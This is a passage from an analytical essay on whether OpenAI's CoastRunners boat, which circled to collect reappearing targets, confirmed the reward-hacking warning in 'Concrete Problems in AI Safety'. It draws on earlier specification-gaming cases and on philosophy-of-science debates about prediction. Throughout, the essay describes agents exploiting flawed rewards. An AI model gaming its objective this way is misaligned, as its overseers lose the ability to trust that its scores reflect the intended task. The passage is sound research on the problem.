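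Amodei told Wiblin that one lesson of the boat was that small changes in a reward can produce big differences in behaviour. The experiment OpenAI reported can't establish this, because it had only one reward and one pattern of behaviour. Testing it would require training at least two agents on slightly different rewards and comparing them. Amodei was using the boat to illustrate something he already believed on other grounds.

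Amodei's answers to Wiblin in July 2017 support this. Wiblin asked whether OpenAI had made noticeable progress on the problems in "Concrete Problems". Amodei named a paper on learning from human preferences, which he had published about three weeks earlier with Christiano, three DeepMind researchers and a colleague at OpenAI. In that work, people compare pairs of short video clips of an agent, a neural network learns a reward function from their choices, and the agent trains on the learned reward. Amodei also said that many people at OpenAI doubted whether anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and that he had been trying to change this with both papers. He had told the story of the boat minutes before, but he did not list it as progress or as something that might persuade the doubters.

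*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from the same month, summarises another talk with him. It covers the difficulty of turning complex goals into reward functions and gives the preferences paper as an example of the work he wanted to see, but it does not mention the boat. The author calls it a rough summary, so the omission would mean little without the interview with Wiblin. Together, the two conversations suggest that Amodei valued the boat as a teaching example and counted other work as research.

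Neither Amodei nor Clark explained at the time why they had chosen to publish this case, beyond wanting to share it. Amodei may have given a reason in the August conversation, when he told Conn and Baum that sceptics such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had doubted long-term AI risk largely because it seemed vague, and that the June paper had gone down well because it was concrete. He spoke of "the promise of real empirical work that I hope we can deliver on". A video of a burning boat going round in circles answers the complaint about vagueness better than an imaginary robot can. Christian, who began working full-time on his book that summer and autumn, similarly told Wiblin and Harris that thought experiments from 2013 and 2014 were by then turning up "in real life".

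### What Clark remembered in 2025

The latest evidence comes from a 2025 speech in which Clark recalled that Amodei, on finding the behaviour, said "I love this boat" and then "It explains the safety problem". Clark added that he had loved the boat too, because it "seemed to encode within itself the things we saw ahead of us".

If Amodei did say this, he had the problem in mind before he saw the boat and was pleased to have found a way to explain it, which is almost exactly the illustration reading. The recollection also partly supports the prediction reading, since Clark implied that he and Amodei already expected trouble of this kind. But that was a general expectation, and Clark did not describe anyone working out that a particular agent should show the problem.

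Clark may not have quoted the remark exactly. It was almost nine years old, he was giving a speech to explain why he was afraid of AI, and his description of the lagoon no longer matched the published one. He also used the boat to make a new point, arguing that it is no different from a language model trained on a confusing reward that goes along with being helpful in conversation. People who retell an event for years tend to remember it the way they tell it. The gist is more credible than the wording, because it agrees with what Clark, Krakovna and Amodei said in 2016 and 2017.

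### How retellings changed the reward

Other writers have changed small details of the story, and some of the changes affect whether the boat could count as a test. The most important change concerns who decided what the agent would be rewarded for. In OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's own score. Amodei confirmed this to Wiblin, saying of the points for targets that "you can't change this because it's the way the game is programmed".

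DeepMind's best-known article on the subject, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), gives a different version, in which the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track". A shaping reward is given for steps on the way to a goal, which helps an agent learn when the reward for the goal itself comes late. The article presents the boat as a case of badly designed shaping and explains that shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based".

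The idea behind that term is that the designer gives each situation a value, and the agent receives the change in value whenever it moves from one situation to another. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a boat that passes through situations worth 4, 7 and 5 and then returns to the first receives +3, −2 and −1, which add up to 0. The same is true of any circle, however often the boat repeats it. Points for targets that reappear don't cancel out like this. In the invented example from earlier, the boat gains 3 points on every circle.

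This is a sound explanation of why the boat circled, whoever placed the targets, but it conflicts with both first-hand accounts of the history. Krakovna and colleagues cited only the December post for the boat, so they offered no independent evidence for the change. Two of them, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had worked with Amodei on the preferences paper and might have known more than OpenAI published, but nothing in the article indicates that they did. Krakovna and colleagues may have used "shaping" loosely, to mean the points that game makers place around a course to keep players moving.

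It matters whether OpenAI wrote the reward or used the game's own score, because a researcher who writes a reward can deliberately write one that fails. If OpenAI had added the points for hitting targets, a suspicious reader could ask whether the team wanted the agent to go wrong, or left a mistake in place because it made a good video. The case would also be stronger evidence about designers, because people who knew about reward hacking would have written a hackable reward themselves. In OpenAI's account, they only trusted a score that somebody else had written for human players. Both first-hand accounts date from within seven months of the December post, and they should take precedence over any that conflict with them.

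Meigs's magazine-style retelling, *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, changes the scoring in another way. It says CoastRunners players race round a track and pick up "extra points" by hitting targets, which suggests that racing also earned points. If that were so, the team had a better reason to trust the score, and the circling was a more surprising discovery. But in OpenAI's account the points came from the targets, so someone who had read the scoring rules carefully could have seen the danger.

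Broadview Press' textbook *Case Study* (2025) correctly describes the reward as a "built-in scoring function" but calls CoastRunners an Atari game. It was a browser game, and OpenAI is the only laboratory known to have described an agent playing the original at the time. Because DeepMind and others had made Atari games a standard test for RL, the error might lead a reader to suppose that many laboratories had trained agents on CoastRunners and could have confirmed or corrected OpenAI's report.

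All of these accounts use the boat to make a point, and the altered detail in the DeepMind article suits its point exactly, since a passage on bad shaping needs an example with a shaping reward. Illustrations change in this way as writers reuse them. But the change doesn't show whether the boat began as an illustration, because writers can just as easily garble the results of a planned experiment.

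### Whether an unplanned result can still count

The documents are strong evidence that nobody set out to test the June paper with CoastRunners, but the boat could still be evidence for the paper. In the mid-1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a faint, persistent microwave hiss in their radio antenna, coming from every direction. They weren't testing any theory about the origin of the universe. The hiss still became some of the best evidence for the Big Bang, because Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had calculated in 1948 that a hot early universe should have left radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. The hiss corresponded to about 3.5 degrees.

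A result supports a claim when it is more likely to occur if the claim is true than if it is false, whatever the researchers hoped to find. The boat is weaker evidence than the example of Alpher and Herman, because they had predicted a number, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described a mechanism and a general expectation. That weakness lies in the claim, so a deliberate test of the same claim would have shared it.

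Intention also matters indirectly, because it affects whether the researchers would have reported the opposite result. Someone who announces a test is under some pressure to report the result either way, but OpenAI was under no such pressure. If the agent had raced to the finishing line, CoastRunners would have remained one of many games in the benchmark, and nobody would have written a post about it. We therefore learn less from OpenAI's report of a failure than we would from a planned experiment, and how much less depends on how many games the team tried.

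In another respect, the lack of a plan makes the boat better evidence. A researcher who wants to demonstrate reward hacking can write a flawed reward, adjust the training until the agent exploits a flaw, or pick a game known to have one. The OpenAI team had little motive to do any of this with a game it wanted as a benchmark. The evidence that it wanted a benchmark comes from Clark and Amodei themselves, who had some reason to describe the result as a surprise because that makes a better story. But their account fits the newsletter and the interview, and nothing in the record contradicts it.

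The discovery was unplanned, but it may not have been pure luck. By his own account, Amodei was excited about racing games as a place to watch agents misbehave. Someone with that interest would watch what the agent was doing, while a colleague who cared only about performance might have seen the high score and gone on to the next game. If Clark is right that Amodei found the behaviour, the concerns of the June paper may well have affected what OpenAI noticed, even though they did not determine what it set out to do. Amodei may also have watched many other agents that summer and autumn that scored highly by racing well, but neither he nor Clark left a record of them.

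## The case that the behaviour was already known

In 1998, almost twenty years before Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat, two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen reported that their RL agent had ridden a simulated bicycle in circles. Other researchers had described a circuit that earned a high score by picking up radio signals, and a program that paused Tetris just before it lost. On this reading, the boat was one more example of something engineers had long been recording, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had itself said in June that such cases existed.

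### Paying an agent to ride in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) had described the balancing part in a Danish magazine that January, in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received five numbers for the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

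This worked because an agent that avoids falling is balancing. Randløv stated the general assumption in her article that the designer sets the reward so that an agent that maximises it will solve the task. She added that the designer needs to know only which situations are good and which to avoid, not the right action.

Riding to a goal is harder to reward, because an untrained agent moving at random will rarely get there. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added shaping rewards. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they recognised that their own reward function rewarded this behaviour.

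Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it travels in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other, so it earns 40 points per lap and ends where it began. Deducting a point for every metre it moved away would reduce the total to zero. The CoastRunners boat likewise lost nothing by returning to where it had been.

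A year later, the cause was clear. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based, the same explanation that DeepMind (2020) gave for the boat. In their formula, an agent that moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* receives an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

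where Φ is the value of a situation and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The values in the middle of a ride cancel. With suitable conditions on the end of the ride, only −Φ of the starting situation remains, which is the same however the agent behaves. The extra reward therefore can't make a bad way of riding look better than a good one.

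Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides for a University of Toronto course, illustrated this with a row of four places and a goal beyond the last. Each move between places costs 1 point, and reaching the goal pays 100. A well-meaning designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction:

- Riding straight to the goal from the first place earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106.
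- Moving one place forward and one back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat it without limit. After 107 round trips it is ahead.
- If moving back also costs an extra 3 points, a round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it would have cost without any shaping.

Klassen then quoted Randløv and Alstrøm's passage about the circling bicycle to show that the problem was not contrived. The slides are dated 24 November 2016, less than four weeks before OpenAI published the boat example. A student on that course could have explained at once why the boat circled.

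This earlier work only partly covers the boat's behaviour. Ng and colleagues showed how to add rewards safely to a reward function that is already right. In CoastRunners, by OpenAI's account, the team added no rewards, and the game's own score was wrong for the purpose. A designer could treat that score as a shaping reward added to an unstated reward for finishing, and the theorem would then explain the circling. But the theorem doesn't help someone who trusts the score and doesn't realise that the reward for finishing is missing.

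### High scores for the wrong thing

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to use only ten transistors. He left the design to a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidates and breeds new ones from the best. A computer set up each candidate as a real circuit on a board and measured its output.

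At first he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. This failed because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. To get the process started, he then also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Circuits that oscillated above 60 cycles a second got a larger reward if they were close to the target frequency and held it steadily, which the computer measured from 20 samples over about two milliseconds.

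Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But when viewed on an oscilloscope, some circuits that had scored well were producing weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell tentatively concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to look like oscillation.

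Layzell had done much the same thing as Randløv and Alstrøm. The real goal gave the search too little guidance, so he rewarded a step towards it, and some circuits got that reward in another way. The measurements were accurate, as the boat's score apparently was, but they covered too short a time to distinguish an oscillator from a radio.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the result because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They argued that the circuit was only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way resembling natural evolution. Amodei and colleagues cited the same circuit as an example of reward hacking. They described it in one line as a circuit "tasked to keep time" that became a radio, and did not mention the ten runs that worked.

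"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites an earlier work by the engineer Adrian Thompson alongside Bird and Layzell's paper on the radio. Bird and Layzell describe a circuit of Thompson's that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without any of the timing parts an engineer would have used. The solution was unexpected, but it did what Thompson wanted, so it is not reward hacking in the same sense as the radio.

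The oscillator experiment was known outside specialist circles by 2004, twelve years before the June paper, when Salon's *When machines breed* discussed it for general readers. By 2022 it was commonly cited alongside the boat. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a version of Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable proxies, opens with both as examples of something "well known".

The Tetris case comes from a program that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. Murphy (2013) presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, on 1 April at a conference for joke research, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real". His software derived an objective for each game by monitoring the console's 2,048 bytes of memory while a person played and looking for values that tended to go up, such as the score or Mario's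 position. A second program then tried sequences of button presses in a simulated console and chose those that made those values rise.

Murphy's program played Super Mario Bros. well and Tetris badly. In Tetris it completed no lines, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed. Murphy did not fully explain why. The program also paused Bubble Bobble when its prospects were poor, and he suggested that pausing there probably counted as modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

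Murphy's Tetris program became famous for pausing the game, but its bad stacking before the pause is more like the boat's behaviour. Placing a piece in Tetris earns a few points, so Murphy thought the program might have had an incentive to drop pieces as fast as possible instead of fitting them together. Good players also place many pieces, but the program could earn those points without playing well.

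Murphy's result is also relevant to the December post's suggestion that an agent might infer a sensible reward from many similar games. His program inferred its objective from a person who was trying to play properly, and a paused game could still satisfy that objective. His method was crude, so the result is weak evidence about better ones, but it shows that people had encountered the problem with inferred objectives as well as written ones.

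### What the June paper admitted

In the section on reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues wrote, "Modern RL agents already do discover and exploit bugs in their environments". They gave "glitches that allow them to win video games" as an example. This seems to concede that the behaviour was already known in June, before the CoastRunners boat showed it in December.

But the sentence has no citation, and it is hard to tell what it refers to. The only video game reference in that part of the paper is to a 2014 recording of Super Mario World in which the player makes the game run arbitrary code. The recording is tool-assisted, meaning that people used software to work out the exact button presses in advance. No learning agent was involved, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the recording only to show what would be possible in principle.

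Murphy's program would have been a better source. In Super Mario Bros., Mario kills an enemy by landing on it, but the game counts any contact while he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. The program exploited this glitch to bounce off an enemy over Mario's head and reach a platform he would otherwise have missed. It was not an RL agent, though, because it searched through possible futures and did not learn by trial and error. The June paper does not cite Murphy's work. Perhaps the authors were thinking of agents they or their colleagues had trained, which nobody had written up.

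The wording in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not quite describe the boat. An agent that uses a glitch to win has reached the goal most players have in mind, in a way the game's makers didn't intend. The boat used no known glitch and did not finish the race. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle is much closer to the boat, but "Concrete Problems" cites neither their paper nor the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

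The evidence for reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues cited was thinner than their confident sentence suggests. They cited the radio circuit, feedback loops in advertising systems and a lot of theory, but no published case of a trained RL agent that had exploited its reward function in a game or simulator. The bicycle agent, published in 1998, was such a case and would have strengthened their argument that the problem was general. Its absence suggests they either didn't know about it or thought of shaping as a separate subject.

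### The theory they started from

Most of the theoretical work cited in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about wireheading. The paper describes Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box as one that "demonstrate[s] reward hacking in a model environment", but the agents in that work were mathematical idealisations. Other theoretical papers it cites proposed ways to design agents that would have no incentive to tamper with their rewards. None of this work would have led a reader to expect a boat that sees its score correctly and earns it within the rules.

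The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of his examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, which has the same structure as the boat's behaviour but on a far larger scale.

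Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book for "extreme scenarios" involving superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, but said that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios. Their contribution was largely to apply the idea of misspecified objectives to systems that researchers could build and test. The idea was already at least two years old, and considerably older if we count the economists' version, Goodhart's law.

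### What was new about the boat

Several features that seem to set the boat apart turn out to have precedents:

| Case | What searched for a high score | Where the objective came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, 1998 | An RL agent in a simulator | The researchers wrote it | It rode in circles near the start |
| Radio, 2002 | A genetic algorithm on real hardware | The researchers wrote it | Some circuits amplified radio signals |
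| Tetris, 2013 | A search program in a simulated console | Software inferred it from a person's play | It stacked pieces badly, then paused |
| Boat, 2016 | An RL agent in a browser game | The game's makers wrote it for human players | It circled in a lagoon |

Murphy had already used ordinary games made for people and put videos of the results online. Randløv and Alstrøm had already trained an RL agent that went in circles. The boat combined these features and added the most important one, a reward that no researcher had designed. In the bicycle experiments, the researchers had written the reward themselves, so they could see what they had done wrong and change it.

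The December post does not describe the boat as a deep RL agent, meaning one with a many-layered neural network, or mention that it learned directly from the pixels on the screen, though people often add both details. Pixels are likely, because Universe gave them to its agents, and a deep network was the usual way to handle them in 2016. If both details are true, the boat showed that an old problem still occurred after a large change in method, from an agent that balanced using five numbers to one that had to interpret a moving picture. This conclusion is tentative because the algorithm remains unknown.

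The comparison with human players was useful too, because the boat beat them on the benchmark's own measure, whereas a bicycle that never reaches its goal has plainly failed. The radio circuits had also looked good until someone examined them, but few people can judge an oscilloscope trace, while anyone can see that a burning boat is not winning a race. The boat made the problem much easier to explain, but it added nothing to the evidence that the problem exists.

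### Predicting a familiar kind of event

Someone can accept all these earlier cases and still think the boat confirmed a prediction. People had watched eclipses for thousands of years before Edmond Halley published a map showing where the moon's shadow would cross England in 1715, and those earlier eclipses didn't make his map any less of a prediction. Likewise, the boat could confirm a prediction even though the bicycle came first, because Amodei and colleagues expected a known kind of failure to keep turning up in new systems.

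This reply is right but incomplete. Halley's map was impressive because it went beyond what everyone already knew about eclipses, whereas the June paper added little to what a well-read RL researcher already had reason to expect about the boat. In the summer of 2016, someone who knew about the 1998 bicycle case but had never read the paper would have had good reason to check whether a boat could collect the same points repeatedly without penalty. The bicycle case was a better guide to this particular failure than anything in the paper's section on reward hacking.

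The paper did add a claim about the future, because Amodei and colleagues expected failures like those of the bicycle and the radio to get worse. Before 2016, a reasonable person could instead have expected them to fade once researchers had better methods and stopped inventing their own rewards. The boat is some evidence against that view, since it came from a leading laboratory and used a ready-made score, seventeen years after Ng and colleagues had explained how shaping goes wrong.

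## Whether it matters that the theory came first

Amodei and colleagues published the June paper before OpenAI reported the boat's behavior, and almost certainly before the agent played CoastRunners. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a result supports a theory more strongly when the theory came first. The philosopher Eric Barnes surveys the debate, including the nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

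Critics of theories about unobservable things had complained that anyone can adjust such a theory to fit the facts already known. Whewell answered that some theories also predict surprising results. He argued that they couldn't do this by chance, and so must be true. Mill thought such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should attach much importance to them.

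Suppose OpenAI had trained the boat in January 2016 and the June paper had cited it alongside the radio circuit. The agent, its score and the paper's general claims would be the same. Whewell would say the paper had less support than it has in the real history, while Mill would say it had just as much.

Even by Whewell's standard, the real boat is a modest success for the theory. He wanted results that a theory could hardly get right by luck. The circling surprised the people who trained the agent, but agents had been exploiting their rewards since at least 1998. It was therefore no great coincidence that another did so within six months of the warning in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

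In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis gains no extra support from being proposed before the evidence is seen, and he explained why it seems to. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some reason for it, while a hypothesis that someone makes up to fit the evidence may have no other support. Any extra support comes from those reasons rather than from the timing. Amodei and colleagues had reasons for their warning, and those reasons would have been just as good if the boat example had come first.

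### Three ways for a result to be new

A result is temporally novel for a theory if it became known only after someone stated the theory. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos both used this idea. The boat result is temporally novel for the June paper, with a little doubt because OpenAI never gave the date of the experiment.

Temporal novelty is hard to reconcile with one of the best-known successes in physics. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way Newton's theory couldn't fully explain when Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right answer. The philosopher John Worrall points out that all serious commentators treat this as important support for Einstein, at least as strong as the support from any result discovered afterwards. He also sees no reason why it should matter at all whether the theory or the evidence came first.

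Elie Zahar proposed a different test in 1973. He called a fact novel if it was not part of the problem that governed the theory's construction, and gave Mercury's orbit as an example because Einstein had not used it to build his theory. Michael Gardner later noted that these two criteria differ, since a theorist can want to explain a fact without using it to construct the explanation. Under the second criterion, which philosophers call use novelty, a fact is novel if nobody used it to build the theory, however long people had known about it.

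The boat also passes this test. Worrall observes that scientists can't tailor an assumption to a result they don't yet know about, so any result they didn't know about when they developed the theory is use-novel.

Randløv and Alstrøm described their circling bicycle agent in 1998, so it was not temporally novel in June 2016. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't cite it. If the paper's general claim was developed without using the bicycle, the bicycle is use-novel for the paper and can support that claim in the same way as the boat. The radio circuit can't, because the paper cites it as one reason to think the problem is general.

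This conclusion depends on what six people had in mind, and a reference list is an imperfect guide to that. Gardner suggested going by what the theorist knew, since people can tailor a theory to a fact without noticing. Other philosophers, such as Jarrett Leplin, object to making a theory's support depend on what the theorist knew and intended. It would be odd, for example, if the bicycle's value as evidence changed because one of the paper's authors turned out to have read about it years earlier.

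Error Statistics (2011), a blog by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, also lists theoretical novelty, which requires that existing hypotheses did not already predict the result. The boat's circling meets this standard less well, because anyone who applied Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theory of reward shaping to the targets in CoastRunners could have predicted it without the June paper.

Alan Musgrave proposed a strict version of this idea, on which a result supports a new theory only if the theory's best rival doesn't also imply it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, objected that this rule has strange consequences. Newton's theory and Einstein's both correctly account for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, so by Musgrave's rule the precession doesn't support Einstein's theory. Worrall thinks it supports both theories but doesn't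 help anyone choose between them. On his view, the boat can support both the June paper's account and the older account of reward shaping, but it gives no reason to prefer the newer one.

### What the general theory leaves open

Worrall's own account depends less on history than it first appears to. He divides a theory into a core claim and more specific claims that people add to it. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which leaves open the wavelength of any particular colour. Physicists can shine light from a sodium lamp through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes. If light is a wave, the pattern supports that wavelength, but on its own it doesn't support the wave theory, because the physicists used it to set a number the theory had left open.

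The bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow supports the wave theory of light much more strongly than the particle theory. Augustin Fresnel's version of the wave theory implied the spot without any special assumption. Supporters of the particle theory could explain it only by adding suitable forces at the disc's edge after the spot had been observed.

Goodhart's law serves as the core claim in the June paper's account of reward hacking, but it doesn't specify which measures will fail. OpenAI wrote of CoastRunners that "it turned out" the targets allowed a high score without finishing, so the team found the flaw through the agent's behaviour. In this respect the boat resembles the sodium fringes more than the bright spot. It showed that the CoastRunners score was a bad measure, which Goodhart's law had not settled.

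The comparison slightly understates the boat's value as evidence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also claimed that this sort of failure happens in many fields, and each new instance gives that claim some support. Anyone could also check the explanation of the boat's behavior by playing the game and watching the targets return, so the explanation isn't arbitrary. Worrall makes a similar point about Neptune. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed an extra planet specifically to explain the odd motion of Uranus, and this was good science because astronomers could then look for the planet.

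### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988) gives the best-known argument that prediction does matter, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. He asks us to imagine someone who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads back the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Most people would give this a probability of about one half. In a second case, someone writes down 100 predicted results before the first toss. The first 99 turn out to be right, and the last on the list is heads. The people Maher asked thought the 100th toss was almost certain to be heads.

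Both subjects assert the same 100 results, 99 of which have come true. Maher argues that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method, perhaps one we don't understand. The person who read back the results has given no evidence of any method.

Suppose you start out thinking that one person in a million has a reliable method and that everyone else guesses:

- After 1 correct prediction, the odds that the subject has a method are about 2 in a million.
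- After 20, they are about even, because a guesser would get 20 right about once in a million attempts.
- After 99, they are about 6 × 10²³ to 1.

The boat is closer to a single correctly predicted coin toss. The method behind the June paper was to look at known failures, work out their general causes and expect more such failures. Suppose you thought this method was equally likely to be reliable or no better than guessing. If a guesser would have been right half the time, one success would raise the odds that the method is reliable to 2 to 1. If a guesser would have been right nine times in ten, the odds would rise only to about 1.1 to 1. The expectation that some agent would exploit a bad reward is closer to the second case, because reward hacking was already familiar.

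Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev had 62 elements in his table and described three more that nobody had found. When chemists discovered one of the three, gallium, their confidence in the other two predictions rose markedly. Maher argues that adding one element to 62 can't explain this, so the prediction itself must have impressed the chemists. Historians and philosophers still dispute how much the timing mattered to the chemists.

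If the boat had impressed people in this way, we might expect them to have taken the June paper's other warnings more seriously, since those warnings were based on similar reasoning. Krakovna, Clark and Amodei don't draw that conclusion in any of their early comments on the boat.

Maher's argument also depends on several conditions. If we already know that a method is reliable, or that it is no better than guessing, we learn nothing more about it from a successful prediction. A successful prediction can even count against a hypothesis. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin first and ask for predictions only when the last toss was tails. Anyone who knows this should expect a subject who called heads on the last toss to be wrong, even after 99 successes. So it matters how a case came to our attention, as well as whether the prediction came first, and OpenAI chose which of its agents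 to write about.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now it makes little difference whether the subject predicted them or read them back, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concluded that the original example is persuasive because the results look like an arbitrary list. Someone who predicts such a list has probably noticed a connection that we have missed.

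The June paper's account of reward hacking is more like the alternating tosses. An agent that maximises a number will do whatever raises it, and a reader can follow this reasoning without assuming the authors had some hidden insight. If Lange is right, the bicycle and the boat support the account about equally well, even though one came before the paper and the other after. Worrall went further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher had not found any scientifically significant way in which the time order matters.

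### Prediction as a sign of something else

Most philosophers who still see value in prediction are weak predictivists. They think a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in a theory, such as a reliable method behind it. Strong predictivists think prediction is better in itself. *State of the field* (2013), a survey by Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, includes an example that helps explain the appeal of both views. A scientist who already has her data pretends to predict what it will show. She is plainly deceiving people, and the deception seems to affect how far we should trust her results. A weak predictivist can explain this by saying that she has faked evidence of some other merit in her theory.

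Christopher Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, took prediction to be a sign that a theory is not too closely fitted to its data. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits every point perfectly has probably followed some of the errors and will do badly on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is a score due to Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

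Score = log-likelihood of the data under the best version of the model − *k*,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits and *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in it. Suppose that a simple model has a log-likelihood of −20 and two adjustable quantities, while an elaborate one has −18 and six. The elaborate model fits better, but it scores −24 against the simple model's −22.

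Hitchcock and Sober imagined two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, because it suggests that she avoided overfitting. But if we can see both theories and calculate their scores, Penny's successful prediction gives us no further reason to prefer her theory.

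Peter Lipton worried about a different fault, which he called fudging. Someone who needs to explain an awkward fact may add an assumption that doesn't belong in the theory. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances get heavier as they burn, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. People are bad at recognizing their own fudges, so a successful prediction can reassure us that nobody forced the theory to fit the result.

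"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written in June without knowledge of the boat, so its account could not have been overfitted or fudged to suit it. But the paper is public, so we can check for these faults directly instead of relying on its date. It lists six sources of reward hacking and allows that the problem may not occur in simple systems. An account this broad can fit many results without any tailoring. Overfitting becomes a risk again when someone decides which source explains the boat. Goodhart's law is the best match, but readers can choose it only after learning what the boat did, and the six sources are defined so loosely that a match is easy to find.

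Roger White argued that prediction still has some value even when we have examined a theory closely, because scientists can never see completely how reliable their own reasoning is, and successful predictions are further evidence about it. This applies to the June paper too. Its reasoning looks sound, but so does a lot of reasoning that turns out to be wrong, and the boat at least showed that what the paper described could happen to a real team.

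Barnes's version focuses on why someone endorsed a theory, however they arrived at it. A prediction carries more weight the more confidently a credible person endorsed the theory without having seen the result. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines a psychic who makes a long list of precise predictions about a stranger's life, all of which come true. The stranger concludes that this is reasonable evidence of clairvoyance, strange as that is.

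The June paper was much less bold. Amodei and colleagues believed that reward hacking would become more common, but they gave no sign of expecting it in any particular racing game. Amodei's team had expected a high score to go with finishing the race. A consequence of a theory can have use novelty even if its authors didn't notice it. On Barnes's view, though, this was at most a weak prediction, because nobody staked their credibility on anything so specific.

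### Evidence that everyone already knows

If use novelty is what matters, old facts can support new theories, but it is surprisingly hard to explain how. On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis if learning the evidence should make you more confident in the hypothesis. Suppose a reader in June 2016 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that reward hacking is a general problem. She thinks that a case like the boat has a 60 percent chance of turning up by the end of the year if the problem is general, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. When she reads OpenAI's post in December, her confidence should rise to

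(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67.

Another reader has known about the boat for years and first hears of the June paper in 2020. He is already certain that the boat circled, so he gives that a probability of 1 whether or not the paper is right. Replacing both 0.6 and 0.3 with 1 leaves his confidence in the paper at 0.5. The boat therefore seems to give him no support for the paper, although both readers have the same facts. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it applies equally to Einstein's theory and Mercury's orbit.

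Colin Howson replies that the reader in 2020 should ask how confident he would be if he knew everything he now knows except that the boat circled, and then see how much adding that fact changes his confidence. Worrall finds it extremely hard to make sense of such a question, because nobody knows what else would change if one fact were missing. The question is fairly easy to answer for the boat, since no reader of the paper in June 2016 knew that the boat circled. It is harder for the bicycle, because researchers might not have worked out the theory of reward shaping when they did if nobody had ever seen an agent ride in circles. A reader who sets aside the bicycle therefore has to decide whether to set aside the theory too.

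Some philosophers have held that facts used to build a theory give it no support. Ronald Giere argued that such facts could never have refuted the theory. Howson gave a counterexample in which someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and finds that 30 percent are black. She proposes that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though she used them to build it.

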